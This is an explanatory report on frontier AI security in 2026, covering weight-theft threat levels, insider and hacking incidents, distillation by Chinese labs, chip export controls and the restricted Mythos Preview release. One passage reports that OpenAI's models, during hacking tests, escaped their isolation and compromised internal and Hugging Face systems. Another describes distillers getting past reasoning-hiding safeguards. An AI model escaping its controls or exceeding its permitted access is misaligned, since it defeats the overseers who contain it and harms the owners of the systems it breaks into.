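RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to attack a company's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. People who discuss AI security now commonly use these security levels.

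| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Updated software, more than a password to log in |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
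| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights cut off from all outside networks except when serving users, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one way in. A well-guarded data centre is little help if somebody left a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

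In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, some measures could take years to implement, and companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Even for SL5, RAND wrote only that one could plausibly claim a system would stop most top-priority attacks. The specialists largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no defence could seriously hinder the most capable states. They had little public evidence to settle this. Officials told RAND that the vast majority of the most ambitious state operations they knew of had never become public.

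### Where the leading laboratories stand in 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both companies as below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at that level. Reuters could not verify the report.

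Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact level, but Anthropic has conceded the main point. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report excluded sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, from the threats its safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could meet a standard that included these threats. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a similar estimate for the industry, with most frontier laboratories finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and a few possibly starting on level 4. The speaker acknowledged that the companies do not publish this information.

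Two incidents in 2026 exposed weaknesses at OpenAI, though neither was a theft. In July the security startup Hacktron took control of two employees' accounts (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*). It used Anthropic's Claude to do this, as part of a programme for finding bugs (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). The break-in does not show whether Hacktron could have reached the weights, because a level 3 system is supposed to protect them even from someone who already has an employee's access.

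OpenAI disclosed the other incident itself. It was testing how well some of its models could hack, with safeguards reduced, when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the incident in its call for governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems. A developer now has to protect its network from its own models as well as from outsiders.

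OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). But Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI labs spend too little on security given the dangers they describe, and that governments should require them to do more.

### Slowing down a terabyte

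The size of a large model gives its owner one advantage over a thief. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, so that the weights fill one terabyte. Sending S bytes over a connection that carries R bits a second takes

t = 8S/R

seconds, since a byte has eight bits. At 1 gigabit a second, the speed of a fast home connection, a terabyte takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit a second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A company that limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding its weights can therefore turn a theft that might be over in an evening into one that takes three months. Anthropic announced in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, that it had begun to use such limits.

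The 93-day delay helps only if somebody notices the theft within that time, and RAND warns that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. So the company also has to monitor the data leaving its systems.

The limit on outgoing data must also allow for customers' traffic. A service that sends out 250,000 words a second, at about six bytes a word, needs 12 megabits a second for the text alone. At that speed, a thief could send out a terabyte in less than eight days. RAND's specialists disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. A limit would probably disrupt work least for a model that the company isn't selling, because the machines that hold it serve no customers.

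### Ideas and the people who carry them

Limits on traffic don't protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. A ten-page description of a method is perhaps 30,000 bytes, which could be sent in a quarter of a second even at 1 megabit a second. An employee who remembers the method can take it without using the network. RAND concentrated on weights partly because many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture, which can leave "in the mind of an engineer".

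People disagree about how much such secrets are worth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that stealing them would be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power to China. Cottier valued GPT-3's technical details far lower, but the main idea behind GPT-3 was already public, whereas Aschenbrenner meant unpublished breakthroughs. If the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, a tenfold saving represents one to two years of progress. A leader's secrets are therefore worth that much only if its methods are one to two years ahead of its rivals'.

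The easiest way to get secrets may be to hire someone who knows them. Aschenbrenner wrote that a Chinese laboratory could offer a researcher $100 million. Trade-secret law protects particular confidential information, but it does not stop people from using their general skill in a new job, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Companies therefore tend to sue over copied files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it was hiring xAI's staff to obtain its secrets, which OpenAI denied. Even if a company wins such a lawsuit, the people who learned its methods still know them.

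Secrets do not always leak, though. People at trading firms told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to destroy their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. He thinks AI companies could do the same, because only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know exactly how a breakthrough works. The example is encouraging but selective, because a firm whose secrets had leaked would have lost its advantage and been less likely to be chosen as an example.

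### Proven thefts and suspected ones

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer was by an employee who did not take any weights. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes the material as covering the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Some of it concerned the design of Google's chips.

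While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. Prosecutors said he told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

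Ding was arrested in March 2024. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to a quotation in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and four other Chinese entities.

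Aschenbrenner had cited Ding's arrest as a sign of Chinese espionage. The ruling makes it a weaker example of that, and the case better illustrates the danger from insiders. Aschenbrenner thought Google might have the best security of any AI developer, yet a disorganised thief on its staff copied files for nearly a year. Nobody has shown that a rival built anything with the files.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the police. It believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The value of the stolen details is unknown.

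In April 2026 outsiders gained access to a model without obtaining its weights. Anthropic had announced that only a limited number of companies could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Fortune (2026), one member's job at a contractor had helped the group get in.

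According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own core systems were affected. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. The weights apparently were not taken, so Anthropic could still cut the group off. But its attempt to choose who could use the model had failed at a supplier on the first day.

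The weights of frontier models have leaked, but through people who were allowed to have them. RAND counted one leak of a leading model by 2024, arguably two, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Claims that China already has the secrets of American laboratories are much less certain. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that he assumed China was downloading all American AI research every night. The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence against this assumption, since a competent spy agency would try to leave no trace.

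### Must a project have state-level security?

After the 2023 intrusion, Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from foreign governments. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and in *Situational Awareness* he extended the warning to the whole industry. He expected AI to become decisive in military competition. He thought that once governments realised this, their intelligence agencies would spend billions of dollars and take extreme risks to get it, and would steal anything a laboratory had not protected against a determined state.

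He thought that the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little, because China would not have the methods to build its successor. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research itself, because the thief could use it to make further progress and erase the American lead. Companies had to start preparing to secure such a model before they had one, because the necessary hardware and data centres would take years to develop. They needed to protect their methods even sooner, because they were already discovering the methods that would produce such a model. One security expert told him that even after a crash programme by a private company, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its first priority. He concluded that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to below 10%.

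Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would leak crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026 without public proof of such a leak. He expected Chinese developers to fall far behind unless they stole American methods. They are only months behind, but this does not show that they stole anything, because they do their own research and can learn from American models' outputs.

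A common objection to Aschenbrenner's programme is that strict security slows research. Staff might have to work in sealed rooms, get several people's approval to run code and know nothing about their colleagues' projects. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that laboratories' security teams are trying to avoid slowing development, and RAND's specialists disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity most. Aschenbrenner replies that each company avoids security measures that slow research because its competitors might not adopt them, although the country would be better off if every company did. He argues that progress at 90% of full speed is better than faster progress that rivals steal at once.

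His reply depends on the size of the lead. A 10% slowdown costs a laboratory 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would erase a lead of L months, and better security reduces the yearly chance of that theft by p, the security preserves more of the lead than it costs when

pL > 1.2.

For a project with a one-year lead, security is worth the slowdown it causes if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points, or by more than 30 points if the lead is four months. These thresholds account only for the race with one rival. Keeping a dangerous model from criminals may justify the slowdown even when the lead is short.

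Tight security would also concentrate power. The measures Aschenbrenner recommends include background investigations, constant monitoring of staff and much less freedom to leave. Some of RAND's specialists wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights. When fewer people know what a model can do, fewer can warn the public or object to how its owners use it. A government project might be safe from foreign spies and still be dangerous to the people living under that government.

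These measures would not reliably stop insiders either. Soviet agents worked inside the Manhattan Project despite its guards and censors. RAND's specialists generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Dividing up information limits what each person can betray, but someone always has to know how the important parts work.

Harjas accepts much of Aschenbrenner's diagnosis but concludes that American laboratories should stop pushing the frontier until they are secure. Harjas argues that if a state can steal whatever a laboratory builds, racing ahead of China mostly helps China. This argument applies most strongly to a company that justifies its speed by the need to stay ahead.

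Security that cannot stop the most capable states may still limit how many actors obtain a model. A laboratory at level 4 might lose its weights to China and still keep them from criminals and less capable states. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, both to hide the theft and to preserve its advantage. Others would then get the model only if that state released it or someone stole it again.

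## How Chinese laboratories keep up: research, distillation and chips

Chinese developers stay within months of the American leaders by combining their own research with training on American models' answers. They have fewer and worse chips than their American rivals because American export controls keep the best ones from them. How long they could keep up without the American models' answers is disputed.

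### What DeepSeek's R1 changed

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released the weights of R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. It hid o1's working from users, partly to protect its advantage over competitors. On a 2024 mathematics contest for strong American school pupils, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%.

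DeepSeek also published its method. It took its existing model, V3, and had it attempt problems whose answers a computer could check, many times each. If an attempt earns the reward r, its advantage is

A = (r − m)/s,

where m is the average reward of all the attempts at that problem and s is their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. DeepSeek gave an early version, R1-Zero, no worked examples to imitate, and it still learned to reason at length.

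A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors had noticed that DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, which suggested that a leading model no longer needed huge numbers of chips. But the figure covered only the final training run, and DeepSeek had said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. Cottier estimated that all the computing for GPT-3 had cost about four times as much as its final run.

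After R1, people mostly argued about how many months behind Chinese developers were. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. In the same article, Alex Stamos, once head of security at Facebook, warned that Chinese developers may be keeping very good models private.

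More open-weight models followed in 2026. GLM-5.2, from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), drew praise in June for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on multi-step tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares two others with closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol, but 81.2 on repairing real software, against 86.6 for Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% at finding facts scattered through a very long text, against 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers ran most of these tests themselves.

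### How distillation works

A developer who wants to distil a stronger model, the teacher, into its own, the student, does four things:

1. It collects or writes questions in the field it wants to improve.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It throws out the wrong and badly written ones.
4. It trains the student on the rest.

The last step is ordinary training on unusual text. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

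L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer after seeing the question and the tokens before it. The student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

Distillation can use a small number of answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers, then further trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation by training a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on answers from its own R1. That model scored 72.6% on the mathematics contest, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek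 gave R1-Zero's trial-and-error training scored 47%.

In distillation, the teacher model can do more than answer questions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which supplies the rewards for trial-and-error training. DeepSeek also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them.

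Anyone who sells access to a model therefore also sells cheap training material for competing models. Suppose each answer is 2,000 tokens long and costs $15 per million tokens. Thirteen million answers, about the number Anthropic says MiniMax collected, would then cost $390,000, excluding the charge for the questions. The price covers the cost of running the model plus a margin, but the buyer also gets some of the benefit of the research that went into the model.

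### The evidence that Chinese companies do it

Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Anthropic published the first detailed counts of distillation in February 2026. It doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese companies used resellers with networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises a letter about Alibaba that Anthropic sent to American lawmakers in June, and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later count.

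| Disclosed by Anthropic | Company | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | (included above) |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | (included above) |
| June 2026 | Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |

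The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so their counts can't be added together. All these numbers come from a company that competes with the accused and favours export controls, and outsiders can't check them. But Anthropic explained how it identified the companies. For example, it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and saw MiniMax switch nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

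On 8 September the American government named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data the company took.

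Some of the advisory's details are odd. It lists models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, and most of the others are also newer than the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gave away. These oddities don't refute the main charge, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for how DeepSeek developed R1.

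China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic says Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to it for "distillation"* (2026, in Chinese). In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. Distillation is standard and legal, and Anthropic also calls it "legitimate". The dispute is about false accounts and broken terms of service, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. American developers also use Chinese work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models, which the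 Chinese companies chose to release.

### Why sellers find it hard to stop

Developers can try to prevent distillation by hiding a model's full reasoning, the most useful part of its answer. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic details cyber-espionage campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek* (in Ukrainian), reports that distillers found ways to get the full reasoning, in one case by disguising the request as a translation job. Hiding the reasoning also makes the product worse for honest customers, who can't see where an answer went wrong.

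Uren describes a trade in China that exists to defeat sellers' checks on who their customers are. Suppliers provide foreign phone numbers, payment services and forged identity papers. If a seller requires a live face check, agents travel to poor countries and recruit people to pass it. Professors, students and programmers use the trade too, and pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they collect free trial credits, share one subscription among several users, and sell logs of their customers' exchanges to Chinese AI developers.

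Those logs are a problem for any defence that looks for suspicious questions. Anthropic found the February campaigns because the same kind of request arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. A log of ordinary customers' exchanges has no such pattern, since real people asked the questions for their own reasons. (It may be poor training material, though, because some resellers charge for a leading model and secretly supply a cheaper one.)

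The agencies advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A company could also pass suspect requests to a weaker model. Either method quietly gives worse answers to honest customers whom the company suspects by mistake, and there may be many of them. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the honest accounts. It will flag 900 distillers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones, or about eleven honest accounts for every distiller's. A detector that required stronger evidence would flag fewer honest customers but miss more distillers.

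Governments could punish the companies instead. Anthropic pointed out to lawmakers that Alibaba has shares listed in New York and does business in the United States. But in June the American government held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist because it didn't want to raise tensions with Beijing. Uren doubts that the American government will risk its wider relationship with China over distillation.

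### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington regards large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in the explanation they gave.

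Judging by the amounts of text involved, distillation appears able to supplement a developer's own training but not replace it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba come to 0.3 trillion tokens, about 2% of that total, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to about 0.002%. Small amounts may still help, since researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong thought 10,750 examples worth using. But such examples improve a model that has already learned a great deal, and a developer has to build that model first.

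R1 is the best evidence of independent work. DeepSeek couldn't simply copy o1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid it, and other laboratories have since used DeepSeek's published training method successfully. V3 also made important gains in computing efficiency. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. More recently, Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a public ranking of models that write code for websites, which is based on blind votes by users. A model trained only to imitate one other model would not normally beat it, though a model that learned from several might.

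Distillation probably matters most in the fields that the campaigns targeted, which Anthropic says were coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. It also helps a follower adapt quickly to a rival's newest model, as MiniMax did. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argues that distilled models may not hold up as sellers get better at detecting the practice. The researchers from Shanghai worried that relying too much on distillation would stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

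### Export controls and smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain performance limits and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections to other chips, and could sell it to China legally until Washington tightened the limits a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. R1 is therefore weak evidence that the controls failed, because the original rules allowed the chips used to develop it. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its more powerful H200, but on 16 November 2026 Washington announced that it would restrict access further.

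Some chips reach China illegally. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before. Senators pressed him about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia was still investigating. He added that Nvidia had developed technology to detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone.

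The number of chips smuggled into China is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is nearly seventy times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. Chinese companies can also use restricted chips by renting computers in other countries.

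Nobody has measured how far the controls widened the gap, because nobody can observe how far behind Chinese companies would be without them. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, a control that doubled a follower's costs would delay it by roughly two to eight months. The lag of about four months falls within that range, so the controls could account for all of it. But American companies also spend far more, which would have given them an advantage even without the controls. The controls probably matter most to a rich company such as Alibaba, which could afford many more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

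Anthropic argues that much of China's fast progress comes from distillation, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the chip controls don't work. It adds that large-scale distillation also takes advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. This argument holds for trial-and-error training, in which the student model must produce huge numbers of attempts itself. It is weaker for training on stored answers, because the American company's chips have already done the computing needed to produce them. Alpaca, for example, was trained this way on only eight chips in three hours.

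### If the leaders stopped selling access

Uren thinks the export controls placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026 would probably have prevented their distillation, but only because the controls kept nearly everyone from using the models. If all the leading American companies kept their new models to themselves, Chinese developers would lose fresh answers to train on. They would also lose tools such as Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, which the agencies say MiniMax used to write its own software. They would still have the answers they had already stored, their own methods, published research and any American open-weight models.

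Their lag would then depend on how fast they could progress alone. If it is L₀ when sales stop, and they advance at a fraction f of the leaders' speed, the lag after a time t is

L = L₀ + (1 − f)t.

A follower that starts four months behind and moves at 80% of the leaders' speed is about nine months behind after two years. At half the leaders' speed, it is sixteen months behind. The followers' speed as a fraction of the leaders', f, would be low if the American official is right and closer to 1 if the people familiar with Chinese developers are right. In either case, the followers would keep advancing and would still reach the leaders' capabilities later.

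Withdrawing their models from sale would slow the leaders too, because sales help pay for the chips that keep them ahead. The companies would also have to act together. If only one withdrew its models, it would lose customers to its competitors, and Chinese developers would collect answers from the competitors' models instead.

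## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release and the open model that followed

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its owner never intended. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw, for example to read private files or take over a computer.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities and build working exploits with little human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. Less than five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that did nearly as well on one of Anthropic's own tests. This case comes closest to a direct test of whether holding back a dangerous ability is worthwhile. Anthropic explained why it was restricting the model and who should benefit, and government institutes and private researchers then measured how close later models had come to matching it.

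### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. Anthropic started Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on general sale. Selected organisations used the model to look for flaws in important software, with up to $100 million of free use.

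Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits worried the company more than its skill at finding flaws, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). A well-protected program has several layers of defence, so a single flaw often gives an attacker only a foothold. The model could turn flaws into partial exploits and combine these into a complete attack.

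Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic expected this ability to spread "eventually" to many other models and wanted defenders to have a head start. They wrote this in September, after an open model had followed, and they do not say when Anthropic expected the spread to happen. Members of an online forum got around the restriction on the first day by accessing Mythos Preview through a contractor, though they apparently did not get its weights.

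Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests of hacking ability, most of which measure exploit building, into one index to estimate how far ahead Mythos Preview was. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 3 and 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, publicly available from 23 April, was about three months ahead.

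Sceptics had objected that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI thinks they were misled because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one the defenders received, and because several of the older tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

ExploitBench is harder. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and counts how many of 16 steps towards full control the model achieves on each. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. On a collection of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview, with 70.5% against 65.6%. Anthropic therefore kept from the public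 a clear advantage in building exploits, along with general hacking ability that people could soon buy elsewhere.

### What the defenders found

The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded by 21 organisations that had used the model. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, and Epoch AI expected it to keep rising because flaws take time to reach public records.

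Several participants praised the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of authorised break-in attempts in under three weeks. Cloudflare, which protects websites, said Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious exploit. This helped Cloudflare's engineers decide which minor flaws to fix first.

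Epoch AI doubts that any of this proves a leap in finding flaws. Companies suddenly had up to $100 million of free use to spend on the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used and heavily checked data-transfer tool, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them there mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws were serious. Those improvements are still useful because people have to check each report.

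If most of the benefit to defenders came from the money, Anthropic could have given them much of the same help by paying for their use of an older model. Withholding Mythos Preview would then have mattered mainly because it kept attackers from using a model that was good at building exploits. Separating the effect of the money from that of the model would require giving an older model the same budget and code.

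### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, both at hacking and overall. But it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, well under half of Mythos Preview's score.

Two months later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced the model's successor, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. Z.ai then released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter model under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them.

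Z.ai achieved this without training a new model from scratch. According to its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, both versions have the same base, and every improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model on selected tasks and examples. Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks, and says its ability grew faster than expected, with exploit-building scores more than double GLM-5.2's. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026, in Japanese) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also measured more than a doubling. If the score on CAISI's version of ExploitBench more than doubled too, GLM-5.3 would score at least 43%, slightly above GPT-5.5. A developer with a good base model and proof that more is possible can evidently make large improvements in two months.

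Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the release as a challenge to Anthropic's approach. Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone may use and change) should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control them. The argument has some force, since Project Glasswing helped only those whom Anthropic had selected. American developers disagreed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with advanced cybersecurity skills three days after the announcement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. They can keep that rule as long as they like, but Z.ai gave up any control over users when it released the weights.

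### Four months behind, or seven

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking range from four to seven months. Both figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2 in two ways.

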